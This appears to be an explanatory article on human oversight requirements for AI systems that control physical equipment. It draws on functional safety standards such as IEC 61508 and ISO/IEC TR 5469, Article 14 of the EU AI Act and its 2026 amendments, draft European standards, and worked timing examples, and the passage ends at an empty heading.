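# Human-in-the-loop requirements in the functional safety of AI systems

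## Functional safety and the place of a person in it

Human-in-the-loop requirements are rules, in law or technical standards, that a person must be able to notice when an AI system is failing and step in before anyone is harmed. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. Where the AI system controls or protects physical equipment, such as a vehicle, a press or a chemical reactor, the engineering discipline of functional safety also applies. Functional safety has terms for what a protective measure must do and how often it may fail, and it counts a person who has to step in as a protective measure.

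### A tank, a pump and a level switch

A pump fills a tank with flammable liquid, and an ordinary controller stops the pump when the tank is full. If the controller fails, the liquid overflows and may catch fire. The liquid is a hazard, or potential source of harm, and the overflow is a hazardous event. To prevent it, engineers fit a separate level switch near the top of the tank, which cuts power to the pump and shuts the inlet valve whatever the controller is doing. Cutting off the flow is the safety function, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. Here, the equipment is in a safe state when the pump is off and the valve is shut. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such control and protection systems working correctly. The strength of the tank wall also affects overall safety, but it is not part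 of functional safety.

These terms come from IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as applicable to every kind of industry and as taking a probabilistic approach to failure. The level switch can stick and the valve can jam, so a protective measure has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. In an example with invented figures, the controller overfills the tank once in five years (0.2 times a year) and the owner will tolerate one spill in a thousand years (0.001 a year). The switch may then fail on at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 of demands, or one in 200, which is a risk reduction factor of 200. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity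 levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The bands apply to protection that has to act no more than about once a year. For functions that work constantly, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. Both measures suit parts that wear out at a measurable rate, but a switch mounted too high will fail on every demand until the design is changed. This is a systematic failure in the standard's terms, so the SIL also governs how rigorously engineers must specify, build and test the protection.

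A person can take the switch's place. An operator who hears a high-level alarm and stops the pump by hand performs the same safety function, and also has a probability of failure on demand, though it is much harder to establish. IEC 61508 allows this because its definition of a safety function covers "other risk reduction measures" besides electronic systems. That phrase explicitly includes non-technical measures, according to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the report word for word under the same title. Good practice under IEC 61508 also ranks the ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 associates functional safety with guards and protective devices. A line in the manual telling operators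 to watch the level is only information for users. If the operator is to do the switch's job, someone has to define what triggers the response and what action leads to the safe state.

### When nothing has broken

Mariani gives the standard definition of a failure, in which a unit stops providing a required function or operates "in any way other than as required". AI systems can do harm in ways that don't fit this definition well. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental automated cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the sensors detected her and the software treated her as an obstacle, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting over the last five seconds. Uber's braking system acted only a fraction of a second before the collision, and Volvo's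 own automatic braking had been switched off in favour of it. On this account, the collision happened without any sensor or program having stopped working.

Engineers call this a performance insufficiency, as opposed to a malfunction. The car industry has a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough. Simkin (2021) points to an annex in ISO 21448 on the implications for machine learning. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* includes both "insufficient performance" and "malfunctioning behaviour".

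Telling them apart requires a written requirement, because nobody can show that a system operated "other than as required" unless someone has stated what it must do. With machine learning, that statement is usually missing. TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification. A model cannot learn what is missing from the data, and it will probably learn what is there, though not always perfectly. The method therefore ordinarily produces gaps in performance, which is why insufficiencies are so common in learned systems.

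More gaps can open after delivery. In data drift, the inputs move away from those used in training, for example because the season changes or a technician replaces a sensor with a slightly different one. In concept drift, the inputs can stay the same while the right answer changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge whether a worker is far enough from a machine. If the machine later runs faster than the model allows for, the sensor readings stay the same, but the old distance is no longer safe.

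Insufficiencies are also hard to notice. A self-test can find a broken wire, but a wrong classification arrives in the same format and at the same speed as a correct one. Classifiers often "fail silently", in the words of TR 5469, by giving incorrect outputs with high confidence. Designers can add monitors that compare incoming data with the training data, but simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the data have many dimensions. An assessor cannot find the fault beforehand by reading the code either. Ladkin notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, and the statistical alternatives are controversial for safety-related systems. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, similarly concluded in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that the methods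 of building AI differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers need other kinds of safety argument.

The best reason for having a person in the loop is that someone looking at the road can see a pedestrian whom the software has mislabelled. The person's job is difficult because no signal accompanies such an error to show that they need to look.

### Where the AI sits

How much depends on that person varies with the job the AI does. TR 5469 distinguishes three uses:

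- AI inside a safety function. A camera and a neural network stop a robot arm when somebody walks into its work area.
- Conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment. A neural network steers the arm, and a light curtain of ordinary design cuts the power when somebody breaks one of its beams.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions. Engineers might use a model to search for weak points in a design.

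If a neural network inside the safety function fails to detect a worker, a colleague with a stop button may be the only protection left. If a light curtain is in place, the colleague is an extra layer of protection behind a device that does not share the network's blind spots. Where AI has only helped with development, oversight means checking its output before the equipment enters service.

TR 5469 gives an example of a finer, two-axis classification. One axis, Usage Level, describes how close the AI comes to the safety function.

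| Usage Level | Position of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions (diagnostics, for example) |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the protection has to act |
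| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it |

The other axis, Technology Class, describes how well engineers can show that the technology is safe. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up for this. Class III is technology for which they cannot identify such requirements and methods. A single product may mix classes. For example, the software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. At Levels A1 to C, TR 5469 allows only models that have stopped learning before they enter service. It gives no way to use Class III technology at any of those levels, because no suitable methods were known when it was published. At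 Level D, existing safety concepts are enough for every class.

Human approval does little to change this. Requiring a person to confirm every output removes the automated decision, which on a natural reading moves the system from A1 to A2. But a Class III model has no accepted route at A2 either, so an approver cannot make up for the lack of a known way to assess the model.

Ladkin stresses that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody can breach it. He adds that courts and other outsiders still treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. He also objects that its picture of AI is too narrow. He takes it to describe a store of knowledge that answers queries with predictions, whereas in the adaptive flight control that NASA tested on a modified F-15, a neural network helped shape the commands to the control surfaces. The passage he quotes has "an algorithm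 and a model" where the published text has a model and its parameters, so he may have worked from a draft. His distinction still matters for oversight, because a person can check a prediction before anyone relies on it but can't read a command in a fast control loop before it moves the equipment.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will hold the requirements. Part 2 will hold guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. The scope keeps the three uses and adds verification to the development tasks for which engineers may use AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry describes Part 1 as a document for use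 alongside the applicable functional safety standards, so it will supplement IEC 61508 and related standards rather than replace them. The latest recorded step came on 11 April 2026, when voting and comments closed on the committee draft of Part 3, an early text that national bodies can still change.

### Four roles

TR 5469 gives a human supervisor two possible tasks, intervening in critical situations and acknowledging the system's decisions. In practice there are four roles, which differ in when the person gets involved. Suppose an AI system now runs the filling of the tank.

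An approver confirms each action before it happens. For example, when the system proposes a transfer of liquid, the pump stays off until the approver agrees. Delay is usually harmless, because the tank stays as it was until the approver answers. However, the approver sees only proposed actions, so this role provides no check when the system fails to propose a necessary one, such as closing a valve.

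A continuous supervisor watches while the system operates the valves by itself, and can override it at any moment. This person can catch a missing action as well as a wrong one, provided they are looking and know what the level should be. Ladkin remarks that researchers have studied the weaknesses of this arrangement for decades.

A responder does other work until an alarm or a request calls them in. This relies on a machine to detect problems, so silent failure becomes the central problem, since an AI system that has misread the level will raise no alarm about it. In that case, something independent of the AI system, such as the old level switch, has to call the responder.

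A reviewer reads the records afterwards, too late to prevent the first spill, but can spot a slow drift in the readings and prevent the next one. TR 5469 describes this kind of feedback, in which incident reports are added to the set of test scenarios.

The familiar labels fit these roles only roughly. The approver is "in the loop" because the system cannot act without them. The supervisor is "on the loop" because the system acts by itself and they can stop or correct it, and the same is true of the responder once called. The reviewer is outside the loop for the event under review. Many writers use "in the loop" for any human involvement, and TR 5469 uses the term for people who "oversee the actions of a system". Its scale of automation levels is more exact. Under partial automation, the system remains under the control of an outside agent, which corresponds to continuous supervision. Under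 conditional automation, the agent must be ready to take over when necessary, as the responder is. Under full automation, the system completes its entire mission without outside intervention, so the only remaining human role is review.

### From noticing to effect

An intervention during operation prevents harm only if five things happen in order. The person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. The action must then take effect on the equipment. At the tank, the operator sees the level pass its limit, works out that the inlet valve is open and the gauge is not at fault, chooses to stop the pump, and presses the button. The pump must then run down before the liquid reaches the rim.

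All of these steps must be completed within the process safety time, which is the time from the dangerous failure to the harmful event if no person or system intervenes. Their probabilities of success also multiply, so if each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about 77% of the time. That is a risk reduction factor of little more than 4, well below SIL 1.

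An intervention based on a misunderstanding can be worse than none. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over. The driver noticed something, made a decision and acted on it, and the car responded, but the driver's misunderstanding made the intervention dangerous. One remedy in TR 5469 is a simulation that shows the supervisor the likely outcomes of each choice. This should help the supervisor understand and decide, but it takes up some of the time available.

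The last link is the equipment's response. A moving machine takes time to respond to a new command, so a stop command given before a collision can still be too late to prevent it.

Thinking in links also helps to analyse accidents. Ladkin mentions two fatal crashes of Tesla cars under Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. The car failed to recognise a truck crossing the road in one crash and a metal guardrail in the other, and neither driver reacted. That description fits a driver who never looked up, one who saw the obstacle but expected the car to brake, and one who was starting to brake but was too slow. An earlier warning might have saved the driver who was looking away or the one who was too slow, but it would have helped less if the driver had seen the obstacle and trusted the car.

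## What the law and the draft standards require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of the links in this sequence. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system and places it on the market, and less on the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the tank-filling system to a chemical plant, the software company is the provider and the plant's owner is the deployer. The overseer, the person assigned to monitor the system and intervene, usually works for the deployer, so the provider has to design for someone it may never meet.

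### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A system can meet this design requirement even if nobody is at the control desk, because assigning competent people is the deployer's duty under Article 26. Much depends on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define.

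Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. This order is similar to the three-step method of ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard, in which designers first remove the hazard where they can and rely on users only for what is left. The paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. Such misuse arguably includes a supervisor's failure to keep watching after months without an incident. If so, a provider cannot design for a perfectly attentive supervisor.

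Paragraph 3 divides the work between the two companies. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use, and they come in two types:

- Measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, when this is technically feasible. At the tank, these could be a stop button and a display of the valve position.
- Measures that the provider identifies before sale but leaves to the deployer. Examples are having an operator present during every transfer, or connecting an independent level alarm.

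The provider may use "either one or both" types of measure. Read literally, this allows a provider to leave all the measures to the deployer, as long as it has identified them and they are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. For functional safety, this is the weakest part of the article, because a provider that relies on the deployer's operators depends on rosters, training and workload that it does not control.

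The Act's recital 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override and to a system that responds to its human operator. It also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". For the tank, a constraint might be a maximum level stored in a separate controller, which the AI system cannot change. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

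Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be enabled to do. Most of them correspond to steps between noticing a problem and correcting it.

| Point | What the overseer must be enabled to do | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Noticing |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output | Noticing and deciding |
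| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Deciding and acting |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Acting, and the action taking effect |

The phrase "unexpected performance" in point (a) covers a system that works as built but still gives a wrong answer, as the Uber software did when it kept reclassifying a pedestrian. An overseer can detect such an error only with information from outside the AI system, such as a view of the road or a second gauge. The article leaves the provider to work out what that information should be.

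Point (b) requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, but not to show that the design keeps the bias low. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five points, so a provider can also argue that a particular system does not need all of them.

The list does not cover how much time the overseer has to act. A system could have a clear display, a trained overseer and a working stop button, but give the overseer only two seconds to press the button. The best legal objection to such a design is that it does not meet paragraph 1, because nobody could "effectively" oversee the system.

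Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and has little to do with physical equipment. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. The two-person minimum is the only number Article 14 sets for oversight, and paragraph 5 is the only part of the article that requires approval before action. Under the rest of the article, the provider can choose a supervisor who intervenes while the system runs.

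Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. The guide refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording, but they did change which systems it applies to and when.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028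 instead of 2 August 2027.

Many systems will be exempt for longer under Article 111, which covers those already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a manufacturer who sells the first unit of an AI-controlled lift in July 2028 can go on selling identical lifts without meeting Article 14. Retraining the AI model could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change of design, but the regulation does not define what is significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

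The second change is to the definition of "safety component". Under the product rules, an AI component is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). A component qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. The new definition specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. Under Recital 7, the provider determines that purpose, whereas an engineer would start from the hazard and work out what has to act to prevent it.

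A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back every system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". Suppose an AI system schedules the tank's pump for the hours when electricity is cheapest. It is excluded if its worst possible error is to run the pump at an expensive hour, but it is a safety component if a wrong output can make the tank overflow, regardless of what the provider calls it.

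The regulation is less clear when the scheduler could overfill the tank but an independent level switch would stop the pump. It does not specify whether to judge the danger with or without the switch. ISO/IEC TR 5469 would place the scheduler at Usage Level C, outside the safety function.

A court could read "failure or malfunctioning" in Article 6(1b) narrowly, because engineers distinguish a malfunction from a performance insufficiency. On that reading, a convenience feature that hurt someone while working as built could fall outside the provision. A broader reading seems more likely, since recital 7 says the aim is to cover AI systems that could adversely affect health and safety. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a cautious provider would treat any output that could injure someone as covered.

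### Which products Article 14 reaches

The third change moved machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. Almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B, so its requirements have to be introduced through the law for each sector. Section B already included aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships, and the European Union has now added machinery. As a result, Article 14 applies through other laws to much of the equipment in which functional safety matters most.

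| Product or use | How Article 14 reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as safety components in electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and medical devices | Directly, unless the Commission limits it for products with equivalent rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation, which must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |
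| Civil aviation | Through aviation rules, whose drafters must take it into account | No fixed date for the rules |
| Road vehicles | Through vehicle approval rules, on the same "take into account" basis, alongside UN vehicle regulations | No fixed date for the rules |

The limit in the second row comes from a new Article 2(13). By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers the legislators gave it. These acts may limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, but they may not reduce the overall level of protection. Medical devices are an obvious field to examine because their rules already deal with software and its users.

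For machinery, the Commission must write the AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III. The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "are reflected", along with the provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. This instruction is firmer than the one for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. Machinery law also has its own requirements for control systems and stopping.

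The list of provisions for machinery omits Article 26, so the Commission has to carry over the manufacturer's duty to make oversight possible, but not the deployer's duty to provide a competent overseer. Workplace safety law may fill the gap, since employers have general duties to train people who use machines. Even so, a machine builder who relies on the customer to carry out oversight measures will have less support from AI-specific law than the provider of a lift.

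### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request, is supposed to supply the engineering detail that Article 14 leaves out. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

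Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43 of the AI Act, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements include human oversight, so the manufacturer cannot use self-assessment unless a standard or specification covers it.

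The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, *Human oversight*, from the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is not sector-specific, so the same clauses must cover both a lift controller and a system that ranks job applicants.

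In the public contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the part on risk management has headings for identifying risk scenarios, for a "reaction timeframe" and for selecting and documenting measures, in that order. A functional safety analysis also establishes the hazardous event and the time available to respond before it chooses the protection. The "reaction timeframe" looks like the draft's counterpart to process safety time, which Article 14 leaves out.

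The next heading in the list is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the draft treats systems that act too fast for a person to step in as a separate case. One example is a neural network that adjusts an aircraft's control surfaces many times a second. Article 14 deals with such systems only through general qualifications such as "when technically feasible". Other headings cover overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments.

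The draft has three categories of oversight measure, which match three of the four roles described earlier:

- Retrospective review measures, the work of a reviewer.
- Alert-triggered intervention measures, the work of a responder.
- Continuous monitoring measures, the work of a supervisor.

None of the three categories is for overseers who approve a system's actions. Only the part on remote biometric identification has separate headings on approval, including one on technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs and one on the independence of reviewers. A provider whose overseers approve every transfer of liquid would have to fit that arrangement under one of the three categories or the general clauses.

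Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight while the system is in use. Retrospective review can meet this requirement if "in use" is read broadly to mean the whole period of deployment. But review alone is poorly suited to any hazard that can kill someone the first time it occurs.

A separate part covers measures left to the deployer and includes the heading "Limitations on residual risk". Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, and the heading suggests a limit on how much of it a provider may pass to its customers. Such a limit would address the main weakness of paragraph 3.

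The draft also goes further than the Act on automation bias. Its table of contents has separate headings for awareness and testing, while Article 14 mentions only awareness. If the final standard requires a test, a warning in the manual will no longer be enough for a provider who wants the presumption of conformity.

The last of the main requirements are four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. In the ordinary sense of these words, the operator at the tank disregards the system by ignoring a recommended transfer, overrides it by closing a valve the system has opened, and reverses its action by pumping the liquid back. A safe state transition leaves the pump off and the inlet shut. The term is broader than the "stop" button in Article 14, because some equipment is not in its safe state when stopped.

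### Where the drafts stand

BSI released the British version of the draft standard prEN 18229-3 on 30 July 2026. DIN published its edition on 7 August and set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for comments in the public enquiry. The committee must address the comments before the standard is published, and the Commission must reference it in the Official Journal before it has any legal effect.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of them, a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. The oversight standard is unlikely to meet that target. The companion draft on risk management went to enquiry in May 2026, about three months before the oversight draft, and iTeh Standards'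 *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives its publication date as 30 March 2027. The quality management standard is further ahead. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records it at the formal approval stage in June 2026.

DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42105 as a draft international standard whose enquiry ended on 16 February 2026, with no published edition. The standard's title indicates that it will contain guidance. Companies anywhere could use it to organise oversight, but following it would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

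### Aviation, South Korea and the United States

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes human authority more precisely than the AI Act does. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts systems by what the AI does and how much authority the person keeps.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
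| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with safeguards | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA's scale gives some meaning to "level of autonomy", a phrase Article 14 uses without defining any levels. It also distinguishes cases that are often grouped together as "human in the loop". At Level 1B, the system suggests a diversion airport, and nothing happens until the pilot chooses it. At Level 2B, the system can change the route while the pilot supervises, so a pilot who does nothing has in effect accepted the change. The concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

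South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties began well before those of Article 14. It applies to "high-impact" AI in fields including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport. Businesses that develop such AI or offer products and services based on it must provide for human management and supervision, a risk management plan, explanations of the results and protection for users. Unlike Article 14, the statute does not break supervision down into abilities such as interpreting, overriding and stopping. Its penalties are also lighter, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

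*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar rules.

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 14. Its requirements come from sector regulators and from state laws on particular uses. California's Senate Bill 1120, for instance, reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed clinicians when health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment. The *AI Risk Management Framework* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls on organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes, but it is voluntary. The same AI-controlled machine may therefore be subject to a specific oversight requirement in Europe but only to general product safety and liability rules in the United States.

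### What has no number

None of these laws states how often an overseer has to succeed. The tank from the earlier example needed protection that fails on at most one demand in 200. Suppose the owner replaces the level switch with an operator, and operators in realistic trials stop the pump in nine overfills out of ten. The tank would then spill about once in 50 years (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year), but the owner tolerates only one spill in a thousand years. An inspector could still find every item in Article 14(4): a clear display, a warning about automation bias, an override and a stop button. The article would not require the inspector to ask for the trial results.

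Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. The Act does not require a corresponding figure for the human overseer, such as the share of wrong outputs that trained people notice in time. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable. A provider who relies on oversight to reach that judgment needs some estimate of how well the oversight works, but the Act gives no method for making one.

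*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that this difficulty affects testing as well as drafting. Standards and quality thresholds suit requirements such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, and a tester can use a checklist for many of them. The paper gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that these methods cannot easily address. A tester can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but needs an experiment with people to find out whether they press it.

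Leaving figures out of the statute is defensible because the same article governs recruitment software and lifts, and no single success rate would make sense for both. The functional safety standards avoid this problem by deriving the target from each hazard, so a small spill and a large explosion have different targets. The draft standard could do the same under its headings on reaction timeframe, residual risk and testing for automation bias, but none of the headings refers to a detection rate or a probability of failure.

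Article 14 also sets no minimum margin between the time an overseer needs and the time available, no limit on how long one person may watch, and no maximum number of systems or alarms per person. There is no minimum for training either. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. For now, a provider that wants to know whether its overseers can do the job has to take these figures from engineering practice and experiments on human performance.

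## Whether a person has time to act

An overseer can prevent harm only if the whole intervention, from the first sign of trouble to its effect on the equipment, fits into the process safety time. The condition for relying on a person is therefore:

detection + alert + noticing + diagnosis + action + equipment response + margin ≤ process safety time

Detection is the time that sensors and software need to register the problem, and the alert is the delay before an alarm sounds or a message appears. The next three terms measure the person's time, and diagnosis includes both understanding the problem and deciding what to do. Equipment response is the time a valve takes to close or a machine takes to stop. The margin allows for whatever the estimates leave out. A supervisor who watches the equipment directly may not need an alarm, in which case the first two terms don't apply, but noticing the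 problem can then take much longer.

### Two worked examples

Both examples use invented figures. In the first, an AI system that controls a chemical reactor's cooling wrongly cuts the flow of water. If nobody steps in, the reactor's relief disc bursts after 12 minutes and hot liquid escapes.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An independent sensor detects the rise in temperature | 1 | 1 |
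| The alarm reaches the control room | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The operator notices it | 1 | 2.5 |
| The operator finds the cause and decides to use the emergency cooling | 5 | 7.5 |
| The operator opens the emergency valve | 1 | 8.5 |
| The cooling takes effect | 2 | 10.5 |

The margin is 1.5 minutes. If an alarm from another unit goes off at the same time and the operator spends 3 minutes on it first, the sequence takes 13.5 minutes and the cooling takes effect 1.5 minutes after the disc bursts.

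Wear can also use up the margin. Valves stick and sensors become fouled, so protection responds more slowly each year (Dearden, 2022, *Specifying SIF Response Time*). For equipment exposed to fouling, Dearden suggests assuming that response time grows by 7% a year, compounded, until experience gives a better figure. At that rate, the reactor's equipment response time would grow from 2 minutes to about 4 after ten years, bringing the total to 12.5 minutes. At the 2% he suggests for clean conditions, the total would still be just under 11 minutes.

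The second example is a mobile robot moving at 2 m/s towards a person standing 3 m away. It will reach the person in 1.5 seconds. A supervisor with a remote stop button takes 1 second to react and 0.5 seconds to press the button, so the robot reaches the person just as it starts to brake. It needs another 0.8 seconds to stop, which brings the total to 2.3 seconds.

The supervisor has less time if the person is walking towards the robot. Machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. The gap then closes at 3.6 m/s, in about 0.8 seconds, which is less than the supervisor's reaction time. Better training might shorten the reactor operator's five-minute diagnosis, but it cannot give the robot's supervisor enough time to act.

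### When the clock starts

Engineers measure the time available to act from different starting points. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the standard definition, which starts at the failure, but its own formula starts when the process reaches the alarm setting. Dearden starts when automatic protection trips, because it may be impossible to determine when the original failure occurred.

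Any of these starting points will do if the time available and the time needed are both counted from it. Counted from the alarm, the reactor operator has 10.5 minutes available and needs 9, so the margin is still 1.5 minutes. An engineer who compares those 9 minutes with the full 12 will find a margin of 3 minutes and wrongly conclude that the operator has just enough time to deal with the second alarm.

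The car industry's equivalent is the fault-tolerant time interval, which the chip maker Texas Instruments describes as similar to process safety time. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the ISO 26262 definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. This makes it a worst-case figure. Engineers can usually record when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how.

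With AI, the start of the time a person has to act can be as uncertain as its end. No part had broken in the Uber collision, so that time could not be measured from a fault. For a performance insufficiency like this one, a sensible starting point is the first wrong output that affects how the equipment moves or what it fails to do.

### How long the equipment allows

For many processes, a first estimate of the time available is the difference between the value at which harm occurs and the value at which the alarm sounds, divided by the rate of change (Akintoye and Harrow). If a vessel fails at 120°C, the alarm is set at 80°C and the temperature rises by 4°C a minute, the operator has 10 minutes.

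Real processes rarely change at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates with a dynamic simulation of a distillation column in a chemical plant. They modelled a loss of refrigerant that overheats a compressor, a closed valve that raises the pressure in the column, and a failed level transmitter that lets liquid drain from the column's base. In all three cases, the time available was well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that a 2007 industry guideline recommends for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not count as an independent layer of protection in any of these cases. The 12 minutes available in the invented reactor would also be too short.

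### How long the person needs

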